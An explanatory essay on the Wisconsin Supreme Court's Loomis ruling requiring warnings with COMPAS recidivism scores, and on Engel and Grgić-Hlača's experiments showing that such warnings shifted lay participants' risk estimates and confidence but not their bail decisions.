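# Christoph Engel's test of the Wisconsin Supreme Court's warning on algorithmic risk scores

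## What the Wisconsin Supreme Court required and why

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a judge may consider a computer-generated score of a defendant's risk of reoffending before passing sentence, as long as the score comes with a written warning about its weaknesses. *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested whether such a warning changes how people use the score. In an experiment with 878 American lay participants, the warning changed their risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions.

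The score comes from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that Northpointe, now equivant, built for corrections departments. These departments used it to plan treatment and decide how closely to supervise offenders. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose it as the statewide tool in 2012, and its use spread from there to sentencing.

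### How the score reached the judge

COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and interview answers to produce a needs assessment, which covers matters such as employment, housing and substance abuse, and a risk assessment. The risk assessment has three bars, each on a scale of one to ten, for pretrial, general and violent recidivism (recidivism means committing another crime). A score ranks the defendant against a similar population and is not a probability of reoffending. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *2020 Becky Young Community Corrections Report* (2020) gives the example of a client who scores four, meaning that 60 percent of a similar population is at higher risk. The bar does not show how often people with that score reoffend.

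The formula is a trade secret, and neither side could say how much weight it gives each factor. According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, the risk scores are based largely on criminal history, with limited use of factors such as criminal associates and substance abuse. David Thompson, a forensic psychologist who testified for the defence, said that only age at first offence, current age and criminal history determine the general and violent recidivism bars. Loomis's lawyer Rosenberg (2015) presented Thompson's account to the court in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*.

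Eric Loomis received a risk score after prosecutors charged him as the driver in a February 2013 drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied any part in the shooting, said he had only driven the car afterwards, and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges: attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges but had them "read in", which allowed the judge to weigh them at sentencing.

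Judge Scott Horne ordered a presentence report, which gives a judge background on a convicted defendant before sentencing. The corrections agent who wrote it attached a COMPAS assessment with high scores on all three bars, along with the department's standing instruction that nobody should use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record, his history on supervision and the risk tools. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement followed by five of extended supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half. When Loomis later asked for resentencing, Horne said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS.

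### Three objections and the court's answers

Loomis argued that the use of the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

Loomis first objected to the secrecy of COMPAS. Defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and Rosenberg likened COMPAS to a presentence report in which the defendant may read the recommendation but not the findings behind it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought the comparison imperfect because the COMPAS printout listed 21 questions with their answers, such as twelve earlier arrests. Loomis could check those answers and point to other evidence that the score was wrong. He had also seen everything Horne had. This reasoning addresses only the inputs to the score. On the day of the ruling, the law professor Danielle Citron objected in *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing* that a defendant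 who can verify his criminal history still doesn't know how heavily it counted toward the total.

Loomis also argued that he had a right to an individualized sentence and that a score based on group data could not provide one. Thompson compared COMPAS to car insurance, where a teenage driver pays more because other teenagers have accidents. The justices largely accepted the description. They noted that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed supervision can score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. They said that it would raise a due process problem if such a score determined the sentence. But as one factor among several, the score gave a judge fuller information, and the judge could still disagree with it. The corrections department expects its own staff to disagree with the tool in about 10 percent of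 cases.

Loomis and the State disagreed about how COMPAS uses gender. Loomis said that it treats being male as a risk factor, while the State said that it compares men with men and women with women. The court did not need to settle this. It reasoned that men reoffend more often on average, so a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both sexes, and that accuracy benefits defendants too. Loomis also had not shown that Horne relied on gender. He had not brought a claim under the equal protection clause, the constitutional ban on unequal treatment, so the court did not rule on whether using gender violated it.

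### The warning and the limits on use

No justice dissented, but the court allowed COMPAS scores only under certain conditions. Any presentence report that contains a score must also contain five cautions, known as the Loomis warning.

| Caution | What a judge learns | What a judge still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's proprietary nature has served as a reason to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores | Nobody in the courtroom can check the calculation | Whether a hidden flaw pushes scores up or down, and by how much |
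| Scores rest on group data and can identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual | The score describes people who resemble the defendant | What share of those people reoffended |
| Some studies have raised questions about whether scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk | Scores for minority defendants call for extra care | Which studies, how large a difference, and how strong the evidence is |
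| COMPAS compares defendants to a national sample, with no completed cross-validation for Wisconsin; such tools need constant monitoring and re-norming | Accuracy elsewhere may not carry over to Wisconsin | How accurate the tool was elsewhere |
| The corrections department was the intended user, for treatment, supervision and parole; COMPAS was not developed for sentencing | The makers had a different decision in mind | Whether the score predicts any worse in a sentencing judge's hands |

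None of the five cautions states an error rate, although the court's opinion cites several figures. It cites a review that put the predictive validity of COMPAS between 0.50 and 0.73 (on the usual measure for such tools, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), and a California study that found 0.70 for general recidivism and less for violence. It also cites an analysis of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, by the news organisation ProPublica, which reported that COMPAS falsely labelled black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputes that finding. The warning reduces all of this to the phrase "raised questions". The justices explained in a footnote that they could not judge how reliable the research was, which is a fair reason for not vouching for a number. But a sentencing judge still cannot tell from the warning whether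 to discount the score slightly or ignore it.

The court also limited how judges may use the score, and these limits bind judges even if they find the cautions unpersuasive. A judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and may not treat it as the determinative factor in deciding whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The judge may still use the score to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether community supervision would be safe, and set its conditions. The presentence report has to list the limits alongside the cautions. An appeal court can check a transcript against the limits, but it has no comparable way to find out how a warning affected the judge's thinking.

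The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate, because finding that someone cannot live safely under supervision goes far toward justifying a prison sentence. Christopher Slobogin of Vanderbilt Law School, who admired the opinion, told ProPublica that, other things equal, a high score would still make prison more likely. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Loomis's own case shows how hard that distinction is to enforce. Horne had never seen the five cautions, but the supreme court upheld the sentence he imposed because he had given other reasons for it and had said that the score made no difference. The court accepted his account, although the court of appeals had read the same record and concluded that he did rely on the score.

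### The reasoning behind the remedy

The Wisconsin Supreme Court gave the purpose of the warning in two places. The cautions would help judges to assess the score's accuracy and "the appropriate weight" to give it, and they were there in part to keep judges from giving it "undue weight". For a page of text to achieve that, four things have to happen in order:

1. The judge reads the warning and takes it in.
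2. The judge trusts the score less.
3. The judge gives the score less weight in the decision.
4. The decision is better for it.

The court did not set the argument out this way, and it offered no evidence for any of the steps. The closest it came was a passage from the legal scholar Cecelia Klingele, who predicted that officials unaware of the limits of such tools would probably misuse them. She may well be right, but it does not follow that officials who know the limits will use the tools well.

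Experiments can test each link. A researcher can ask people what they remember of a warning, and how likely they think a new crime is after reading it. To measure weight, the researcher gives the warning to some people and withholds it from others, then compares their decisions on the same cases. Testing the fourth link requires cases whose outcomes are already known. One link can hold while the next fails. Someone may doubt the score more after reading the warning and still decide exactly as before. Nor does the fourth link follow from the third, because discounting a score helps only where the score would have led the judge to a worse decision. A judge who distrusted every score equally would discount the good predictions along with the bad, and so would not be giving the scores "appropriate weight".

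### Early doubts

Lawyers questioned the court's reasoning as soon as the ruling appeared. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the majority, in effect doubted whether judges could understand what they were reading. She wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides at oral argument how COMPAS works and received few answers. They then refused Northpointe's request to file a brief explaining it, although, she wrote, "the court needed all the help it could get." She would have required every sentencing judge to evaluate the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. Judges would then have to do more than read a notice, since writing about a caution requires engaging with it.

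The Harvard Law Review's 2017 comment on *State v. Loomis* predicted that the warning would fail for three reasons. The warning does not indicate how strong the criticisms of the tool are, so judges cannot work out how far to discount a score and might discount it too much. Judges also lack the information and training to evaluate the tool themselves. Finally, they are under pressure to use it, because some states require risk assessments, the drafters of the Model Penal Code endorse them, and people find it hard to defy an algorithm's recommendation. The comment also cites anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever figure is available, however weak, and adjust too little. A judge who anchors on a high score may lengthen a sentence without noticing.

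*Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks*, a notice from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), quotes a similar criticism from Citron, that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction. If that holds for judges, making them more suspicious of risk scores would not make them rely on the scores less. Katherine Freeman, in another law review, complained that the court had offered only "a series of warning labels".

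The critics based these forecasts on general research into how people treat computers and numbers, and none had tested this warning. The court has a reasonable reply. The research on COMPAS conflicted, and the justices asked for regular updates to the cautions as new data arrived. They also paired the warning with limits on use and a duty to give reasons. The Harvard Law Review comment preferred to exclude tools with secret methods, or to restrict them until more studies existed, but that would have sent judges back to the unaided intuition that the court also distrusted. A little evidence suggests that Wisconsin judges do not simply follow the score. Loudermilk Bhatia (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, a student thesis using the state's corrections data, found that COMPAS risk levels may not correspond to sentence length. However, sentences depend heavily on the offence,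 so the finding cannot show that the warning was the cause.

The requirement still appears to stand. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in force. The caution about comparing offenders with a national sample was already partly out of date when the court wrote it. According to *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), an internal notice from the Wisconsin Department of Corrections, the department stopped using the national sample for new assessments on 25 January 2016, more than five months before the ruling. It replaced the sample with Wisconsin groups, the largest containing 76,776 assessments, and still compared men and women separately.

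Norming of this kind changes whom a defendant is ranked against. Validation checks whether people with high scores reoffend more often, and the court's caution about it stayed relevant longer. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections still described independent validation as ongoing in its report for fiscal 2020. Four years later, Loudermilk Bhatia judged the tool valid "on a general level" but still called for rigorous external validation.

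## How the authors measured the effect of machine advice

Christoph Engel is a legal scholar who runs experiments, and Nina Grgić-Hlača is a computer scientist. Their test of the Loomis warning builds on an earlier study they did with Krishna Gummadi of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019). In that study, they examined the more basic question of whether people change their minds at all when a computer offers a prediction. They use the term "machine advice" for a computer's prediction given to a person who keeps the final decision.

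The researchers took a set of past cases and had each participant judge every case twice, before and after seeing the machine's advice. Comparing court records would not have cleanly isolated the effect of the advice, because courts that use COMPAS differ from courts that don't in their laws, judges and defendants. A court that already cared more about accuracy may also have been quicker to adopt the tool.

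### One trial, step by step

The cases come from the data behind the ProPublica analysis that the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited. The data cover 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had COMPAS scores. The researchers drew 50 at random from a subset of 1,000 that Julia Dressel and Hany Farid had used in 2018 to compare people's predictions with those of COMPAS. The ground truth for checking predictions is police records of whether each defendant committed another crime within two years.

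In each trial, the participant read a short description giving the defendant's sex, age, charge, adult convictions and juvenile record. One described a 27-year-old man facing a misdemeanour charge of domestic violence, with three earlier convictions and no juvenile charges. The participant predicted whether he would commit another crime in the next two years and rated their confidence from one to seven. The next screen reported that a computer program similar to the one used by Broward County judges expected him to commit a crime, and that the program was right for 68 percent of defendants. With the first answer still visible, the participant made a second prediction and rated their confidence again. (In this case the advice was wrong, since the records show no new crime.)

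The gap between a participant's answers before and after seeing the advice measures reliance, or how far the decision moves toward the advice. Because each participant is compared with themselves, differences in how harsh people are don't distort the measure. But someone who has just given an answer may stick to it to stay consistent, and a judge normally receives the risk score with the rest of the file, not after making a first decision. Engel and Grgić-Hlača later added a version of the warning experiment without the first answer.

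The researchers generated the advice with their own model instead of COMPAS, because the COMPAS formula is secret and they could not tell exactly what its score represents. They trained the model on the Broward County data using logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The model's accuracy is close to the figure of about 65 percent that earlier studies found for COMPAS, but it gives a yes or no, while a Wisconsin judge sees bars from one to ten. The researchers justified telling participants the accuracy rate partly by saying that the Wisconsin court had required such information. The Loomis warning contains no such figure, so the participants knew more about the tool's reliability than a judge learns from the warning.

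### How often the tool was wrong

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues write twice that their tool predicted a new crime for 18 of the 50 defendants, but their count of answers implies 16. The 103 participants gave 1,648 answers in cases where the tool predicted a new crime, or 16 per participant.

The tool predicted a new crime for 16 defendants, not 18, as the paper's other figures show. Police records show that 24 of the 50 defendants reoffended. Three quarters of the tool's errors were false negatives (crimes it failed to predict), and the rest were false positives (predicted crimes that did not happen). If there were *x* false positives and 3*x* false negatives, the tool correctly identified 24 − 3*x* reoffenders and predicted a new crime for 24 − 2*x* defendants in all. Sixteen such predictions give *x* = 4, so there were 4 false positives, 12 false negatives and 34 correct predictions out of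 50, which is 68 percent. Eighteen would give *x* = 3 and an accuracy of 76 percent, which contradicts the figure on the participants' screens. The paper's appendix lists every case and confirms the count of 16.

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool predicted a new crime | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Tool predicted no new crime | 12 | 22 | 34 |
| Total | 24 | 26 | 50 |

The tool missed half of the reoffenders, including a 63-year-old man with no earlier convictions. It was right 75 percent of the time when it predicted a new crime and 65 percent of the time when it predicted none. Participants saw only its overall accuracy, so they had to use the case descriptions to judge when to trust it. They needed to do this to achieve calibrated reliance, which means following advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

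Those two percentages depend heavily on how many defendants in the sample reoffended. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that the source data exaggerate that share. ProPublica's journalists correctly dropped people who had not reoffended and could not be followed for two full years, but they kept people with equally short follow-up who had reoffended. That raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error has little effect on COMPAS's overall accuracy, but it changes how often each kind of prediction is right. If the tool kept its error rates from the 50 cases in a population where 36.2 percent reoffend, its predictions of a new crime would be right about 65 percent of the time and its predictions of no new crime about 75 percent. In the experiment, predictions of a new crime were right more often. A court therefore can't learn from these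 50 cases which kind of prediction deserves more trust.

### How much the advice changed

For Study 1, the researchers recruited 108 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and kept the 103 who passed two attention checks. Each received £2 for about 25 minutes' work. Each made a pair of predictions for each of 50 cases, for a total of 5,150 pairs.

Participants changed their prediction in 390 of the 5,150 cases, or 7.6 percent. They moved toward the advice in 340 of these and away from it in 50. Agreement with the machine rose from 71.7 to 77.3 percent, and accuracy rose from 60.2 to 61.6 percent. The gain in accuracy is less than one more correct answer in 50 cases for the average participant. Someone who copied the advice every time would have got 34 of the 50 right, about three more than the average participant got after seeing it.

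Part of the explanation is that the advice rarely gave people new information. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) compared COMPAS with the pooled predictions of lay people on the 1,000 cases from which the 50 come. Both gave most weight to earlier convictions and age. They agreed on about 68 percent of defendants and were both wrong about 19 percent of all defendants, where advice could not correct the human mistake. But participants in Study 1 also kept their own answer in 77 percent of the 1,458 instances where they disagreed with the machine before seeing its advice.

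The researchers also concluded that people follow the advice more readily when it favours the defendant. Participants changed their answer in 8.45 percent of cases when the tool predicted no new crime, and in 5.7 percent when it predicted one. This comparison is misleading because participants had far more opportunities to disagree with a favourable prediction. They initially predicted a new crime in 48 percent of cases, while the tool did so in only 32 percent. Among disagreements alone, unfavourable advice had the larger effect, resolving a net 80 of 309 (26 percent), compared with a net 210 of 1,149 (18 percent) for favourable advice. The reported difference also weakened to borderline significance (p = 0.089) once the researchers allowed for differences between individual cases.

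Confidence varied more than the predictions did. Participants were about one point more confident on the seven-point scale after seeing advice that matched their first answer than after seeing advice that contradicted it. The advice may not have caused all of that gap, since people probably agree with a machine more often on easy cases, where they would be more confident anyway.

### Feedback and money

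A judge who used the tool for years might learn when to trust it. Study 2 imitated this by telling 100 new participants, after every case, whether the defendant had reoffended. The participants were split into five groups. One group saw the cases in random order, and the other four saw them in orders arranged so that the early advice was mostly right, mostly wrong, mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable. None of this had a detectable effect on how often people changed their predictions after seeing the advice. Real judges get much less feedback. They hear about only some defendants, mostly those they released, and long after the decision.

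Study 3 used money to raise the stakes. In one treatment, participants gained 20 pence for each correct prediction and lost 20 pence for each wrong one. They were no more likely to change their answers after seeing the advice than participants in Study 1, who were paid the same however well they predicted. Participants in the Study 3 treatment were right 59.6 percent of the time, which would earn a bonus of £1.92, while copying the machine throughout would have earned £3.60.

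Two other treatments penalized one kind of error more heavily than the other. Participants who were penalized more for missing a reoffender predicted new crimes more often from the start, but did not rely more on the advice. Reliance rose only in the last two treatments, which paid 10 pence for every answer that matched the machine's, whether or not it was correct. The rate of changed predictions rose by 6.2 and 7.9 percentage points, roughly double the rate in Study 1.

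The null results are weaker evidence than they appear, because each treatment had only 20 participants. In Study 3 the margin of error on each effect was nearly four percentage points either way, about half the rate at which people changed their answers in Study 1. The study can rule out a large effect of paying for accuracy, but not a moderate one.

### Lay people in place of judges

The participants were not judges and did not closely resemble the American public. In Study 1, 82 percent were white, 60 percent had a bachelor's degree and 54 percent called themselves liberal. The researchers recruited people who reported jury service, but only 74 percent confirmed it when asked again. Jury service is also limited preparation, because jurors don't decide bail.

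*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) makes the general objection that online participants do not represent experts and only make predictions, while experts make decisions. It still defends such studies as a way to find general patterns in how people use algorithms. One such pattern, people's preference for their own judgment, seems to extend to professionals. In *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms* (2025), Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues gave the same kind of Broward County descriptions to 1,019 people with experience in policing or law. Participants made a forecast, received advice from an algorithm, a judge or a survey of other people, and could then revise their forecast. Seventy-nine percent moved less than halfway toward the advice, compared with 72 percent in a similar experiment on a national sample. This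 suggests that lay people are a reasonable stand-in for legal professionals, but under 3 percent of the respondents had been judges.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did not test judges because they considered it unethical to experiment on judges deciding real cases. They also argued that judges deciding hypothetical cases would differ in their experience with risk tools and in their local attitudes to bail, which could distort the results.

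The ethical concern is serious, but it does not rule out all experiments with judges. Researchers have since run a randomized trial of risk assessments with real judges, which *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) includes in its review of the field. The second reason, that judges differ from one another, is weaker. Random assignment would spread those differences across treatments, just as it does with lay people, and in Study 1 each participant was their own comparison anyway. A varied group of judges would make the results noisier and require a larger sample, but it would not bias them. Finding enough judges is probably the harder problem, since Kennedy and colleagues reached so few.

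### Bail, low stakes and police records

*Loomis* concerned sentencing, while the experiment was about bail. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, a sentence normally reflects retribution and deterrence as well as risk. Bail depends much more on risk, so a researcher can check a bail decision against what the defendant later did, whereas no record can show that a six-year sentence was correct. If advice about risk has little influence on bail, it will probably have even less on a sentence, where other considerations also matter. The bail task also resembles one use the Wisconsin court allowed, which is judging whether someone can live safely in the community.

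In the 2019 study, the researchers asked participants only for predictions, not bail decisions, because lay people differ in how willing they are to jail someone. The study therefore can't show whether a person who changes their estimate of the risk also changes their bail decision. The warning experiment added a bail decision to test this.

The descriptions were also much simpler than a real case file. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, note that presentence reports, victim statements and a defendant's demeanour add inconsistent and irrelevant information. In their experiment, adding ten risk factors to the descriptions of defendants barely improved people's predictions but made statistical models better at ranking defendants by risk. Judges may therefore have more to gain from good advice than the participants did, but they wouldn't necessarily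 take it.

Nobody's liberty depended on the answers. The researchers reasoned that if immediate payments for accuracy did not increase reliance on the advice, the subtler incentives that judges face would not either. This is hard to accept, because a judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime has more at stake than 50 pence. Fear of that outcome could lead the judge to follow the advice as a defence against blame, or to ignore it and detain more people.

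Police records are an imperfect measure of whether defendants reoffended. Many crimes go unreported, and the number of arrests depends partly on how heavily police patrol an area. The records also cover two years, whereas a judge setting bail is concerned with the period before trial. These flaws affect every accuracy figure in the study, including the tool's 68 percent and the participants' small improvement, but not the measures of reliance. Those count how often participants moved toward the advice, which requires only their two answers and the advice.

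## What the warnings changed and what they did not

Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested the Loomis warning on fifty past cases with known outcomes, as in 2019, but changed the questions. The earlier participants had predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime and rated their confidence. The new participants estimated how likely a new crime was, decided whether to grant bail, and also reported their confidence. A yes-or-no prediction would not have shown a drop in someone's estimate from 80 to 60 percent, since both count as a yes.

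According to the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods' *Report 2020–2023*, which covers Engel's group, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one version of the materials. The eight variations need at least one group without a warning for comparison, so an even split of the 878 participants would put at most about 98 people in each group, compared with 20 in each of the 2019 treatments on feedback and payment.

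### The court's own warning

In the first treatment, participants read the cautions in the court's own words alongside the machine advice. The warning changed their estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. This result contradicts the assumption behind the court's remedy that people who doubt the advice will decide differently.

Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. For bail decisions this was almost inevitable, because people who refuse bail to the same defendants as before make the same mistakes. Improvement was not very likely anyway, since the warnings describe the tool as a whole and give almost no indication of which predictions are wrong.

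Only the caution about minority offenders singles out a group, and participants could not apply it because the case descriptions, carried over from 2019, did not mention race. Two other cautions fitted the task badly. The lack of a Wisconsin validation has no bearing on defendants from Florida, and the caution that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing matters less to someone deciding on bail. A Wisconsin judge sentencing a Wisconsin offender has more reason to act on the warning, so the experiment may understate its effect in that setting.

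### How an estimate can change without changing the decision

The risk level above which a person refuses bail depends on how they weigh two mistakes. Let *R* be the harm of releasing someone who reoffends, *D* the harm of detaining someone who would not have reoffended, and *p* the estimated chance of a new crime. Refusing bail is the better choice when *pR* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, or when *p* is above *D*/(*D* + *R*). Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad refuses bail when *p* is above 50 percent, while the threshold rises to 67 percent for someone who thinks wrongful detention is twice as bad.

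In an invented example, a participant refuses bail when she puts the risk of a new crime above a threshold of 50 percent. After learning that the tool predicts a new crime, she estimates one defendant's risk at 70 percent. With the warning, she would have estimated 62 percent. She would trust the tool less and be less sure of herself, but she would still refuse bail. The warning changes her decision only for defendants close to her threshold, such as one whose risk she would estimate at 53 percent without the warning and 47 percent with it. If her estimates for fifty defendants were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, lowering them all by eight points would change about four decisions, while lowering them by two points would change one.

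Distrust can also raise estimates of risk, because a person who discounts a prediction of no new crime should think the defendant more dangerous than before. Some defendants would then lose bail because of the warning and others would gain it, and the total number released might hardly change. To detect this, a researcher has to compare each decision with the advice for that case instead of relying on the overall release rate.

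Seeing a risk score may also change how much risk people will accept. Green and Chen (2020), who ran an experiment with 2,140 lay participants on two kinds of government decision, point out that such decisions balance risk against other goals. More accurate predictions therefore need not improve decisions, particularly if seeing a score makes people give more weight to risk and less to those goals. A warning that lowered someone's estimate of the risk would achieve little if the score had also lowered the level of risk they would accept.

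People can also go against advice they believe. The Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods describes later work in which Engel and two colleagues found that COMPAS gives much more weight to avoiding false negatives than to avoiding false positives. A judge who weighs those errors differently has a reason to release some high-scoring defendants even if the judge trusts the score, and a warning about reliability doesn't change that reason.

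### Plainer words, an accuracy figure and different cases

The court's cautions are written for lawyers, so participants might have found them hard to use. In the second treatment, Engel and Grgić-Hlača put the warning into plain language, and the results were essentially the same. This counts against the idea that a better-drafted warning would have made the remedy work. It also fits the first result, since participants would hardly have changed their estimates if they had not understood the original warning.

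The researchers then added the information that machine predictions have low accuracy. This addresses the complaint that the warnings leave out how inaccurate the tool is, but the results again barely differed. The information wasn't clearly a reason to rely on the tool less. In the 2019 experiment, the tool was right for 68 percent of defendants, while participants were right only 60 percent of the time before they saw its advice. Someone who knew both numbers would have followed the tool more often. People rarely know their own error rate, and without it they cannot tell whether a tool with low accuracy is less accurate than they are.

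Another possible explanation is that participants were sticking to the decisions they had made before seeing the machine's advice, so a warning about it would have had little effect. To test this, participants in a further treatment saw the machine's prediction before making any decision. The court's warning still had no effect on whether they granted bail.

In two more treatments, the researchers included more defendants who had committed violent crime than a random draw would. One group received machine predictions of any new crime, and the other received predictions of violent crime, which COMPAS scores separately. Neither treatment altered the results. A warning that changed no decisions among mostly minor cases could have changed some here, because the threshold for detaining someone depends on how bad a participant considers each kind of error. If a participant thinks that releasing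 a violent reoffender is four times as bad as detaining someone harmless, the threshold drops from 50 to 20 percent, and a different set of defendants falls close to it.

### Feedback, payment and graphical warnings

In the 2019 experiment, neither feedback nor payment for accuracy had a detectable effect when tried separately. Engel and Grgić-Hlača combined the two: they told participants what each defendant had gone on to do and paid them for accurate predictions. The combination had a small, weakly significant effect, which by the usual convention means that chance alone would produce a result at least as large between 5 and 10 percent of the time.

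In the last treatment, the researchers added strong graphical warnings to the feedback and payment. Participants became less likely to follow the advice, and the effect was now significant at the 5 percent level. This is the only version in which a warning clearly did what the Wisconsin court wanted, in the narrow sense that people relied on the algorithm less. But their reliance fell more where its advice was closer to the truth.

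Distrusting all of the tool's advice equally makes predictions less accurate, because the tool is right more often than participants when the two disagree. Out of every 1,000 predictions in the 2019 experiment, the tool got 680 right and participants on their own got 602 right. They disagreed on 283. Because the predictions were yes-or-no, exactly one of the two was right in each disagreement. The tool's overall lead of 78 therefore means that it was right in about 180 of the disagreements, or 64 percent, and participants were right in the other 36 percent.

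In an invented example of 100 disagreements, a participant follows the advice in 50 before a warning and in 25 after it. The table shows how many of the 100 cases she gets right, depending on which advice she stops following.

| Use of the advice | Correct advice followed (of 64) | Wrong advice followed (of 36) | Cases she gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, half followed | 32 | 18 | 50 |
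| Warning, distrust spread evenly | 16 | 9 | 43 |
| Warning, distrust aimed at wrong advice | 25 | 0 | 61 |
| Warning, distrust aimed mostly at correct advice | 11 | 14 | 33 |

The last column adds the correct advice she follows to the wrong advice she rejects. If she spreads her distrust evenly over correct and wrong advice, she gets seven fewer answers right, because her own judgment is worse on average than the tool's. If she rejects mostly correct advice, she gets seventeen fewer right. She follows the tool 25 times in all three rows with a warning, so a court that measured only how often people defer to it could not tell the best outcome from the worst.

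The loss in the second row depends on the tool being more accurate than the person. A judge who was right 75 percent of the time without help would do better to ignore a tool that was right 68 percent of the time, so even a crude warning would improve decisions. The fifty cases aren't enough to tell whether judges are that accurate.

People may reject the better advice because they keep the advice that looks sensible to them. The Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods reports another study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, also using COMPAS data, in which people preferred advice from algorithms that made human-like errors over advice from algorithms that complemented what humans know. A machine can correct someone's mistake only by disagreeing with them, so people who respond to an alarming graphic by trusting their own impression will reject the corrections first. This is a guess,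 and the experiment did not test it.

Feedback on fifty cases is also weak evidence of whether the tool is more accurate than the participant. At the 2019 rate, a participant would disagree with the tool about 14 times. Even if the tool is right in 64 percent of disagreements on average, roughly one in five participants would find it right in no more than half of those 14, and so no better than they were. They would also be looking at a graphic suggesting that they should expect this.

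### What the null results can exclude

A failure to detect an effect on bail decisions could mean that there was none or that the experiment was too small to reveal it. If 98 people in one group each judged fifty cases, they would make 4,900 decisions, but these would not be independent, because a person who is harsh on one defendant tends to be harsh on the next. The standard correction divides the number of decisions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of decisions per person and *r* is the correlation between two decisions by the same person. With *m* = 50 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 4,900 decisions carry about as much information as 830 independent ones. Recruiting more people would therefore add much more information than asking each person about more cases.

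In the 2019 experiment, with 20 people in a treatment and 103 in the comparison group, the margin of error on the rate at which people changed their answers was nearly four percentage points either way. Two groups of 98 would narrow it to roughly 2.3 points, if people differ as much in their bail decisions as they did in those predictions.

Participants in 2019 changed their answers in only 7.6 percent of cases after seeing the advice. If advice moves bail decisions about as rarely, a warning has little influence to remove. An estimate close to zero would then rule out a warning that halved the influence, a drop of 3.8 percentage points, but not one that cut it by a quarter, a drop of 1.9 points.

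The contrast between estimates and decisions also partly reflects how each was measured. A small shift in a person's judgment changes their estimate, but it changes their yes-or-no decision only if it crosses the threshold. When a measure follows a bell curve, splitting it in two at the middle loses about a third of the information about a shift, and splitting it elsewhere loses more. A warning could therefore have a statistically significant effect on estimates but not on decisions, even if the changed estimates influenced decisions exactly as the court hoped. Showing that the estimates did not influence decisions this way would require finding fewer changed decisions than the shift in estimates predicts, which is a harder test than finding no significant change.

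The null result is more convincing because it was repeated across treatments. Six versions left bail decisions unchanged: the court's warning, the plain-language warning, the accuracy information, the version without a first decision and the two with more violent crime. If the warning had a real effect and each comparison had an even chance of detecting it, the chance of missing it all six times would be one in 64. The true figure is higher, because the comparisons may have shared an unwarned group, and a fluke in that group would affect them all. Still, the comparisons could easily have missed a small effect but are unlikely to have missed a large one through several changes of wording, procedure and cases.

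### How much weight the harmful effect can bear

The evidence that strong warnings backfire is weaker. If none of the eight treatments had any effect, testing each at the 5 percent level would still produce at least one false positive about 34 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁸, assuming the tests are independent). A common correction is to divide the 5 percent by the number of tests, which would require a p-value below about 0.6 percent here.

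This result is less suspicious than a significant effect in a random place, because it appeared in the most forceful treatment, where an effect was most likely, and feedback and payment alone had already produced a weaker effect. But those two results don't show that the graphics strengthened the effect. Suppose, again as an invented example, that feedback and payment reduced reliance by three points and that feedback, payment and graphics together reduced it by four, each with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Only the second effect is significant at the 5 percent level, but the two differ by one point, well within the margin of error. Since the graphics always came with feedback and payment, the experiment also provides little evidence about their effect in a courtroom that offers neither.

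The pattern of rejecting the better advice is harder still to establish, because it depends on comparing cases as well as people. If the advice was wrong as often as in 2019, only 16 of the fifty predictions were wrong. A few unusual defendants among those 16 could produce the pattern, and adding participants would not rule this out, since they would all judge the same defendants. Similarly, in the earlier experiment, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues first found that participants' predictions were related to what defendants did, even after accounting for the machine's advice, as though people could sense when the advice was wrong. The relationship was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between individual cases.

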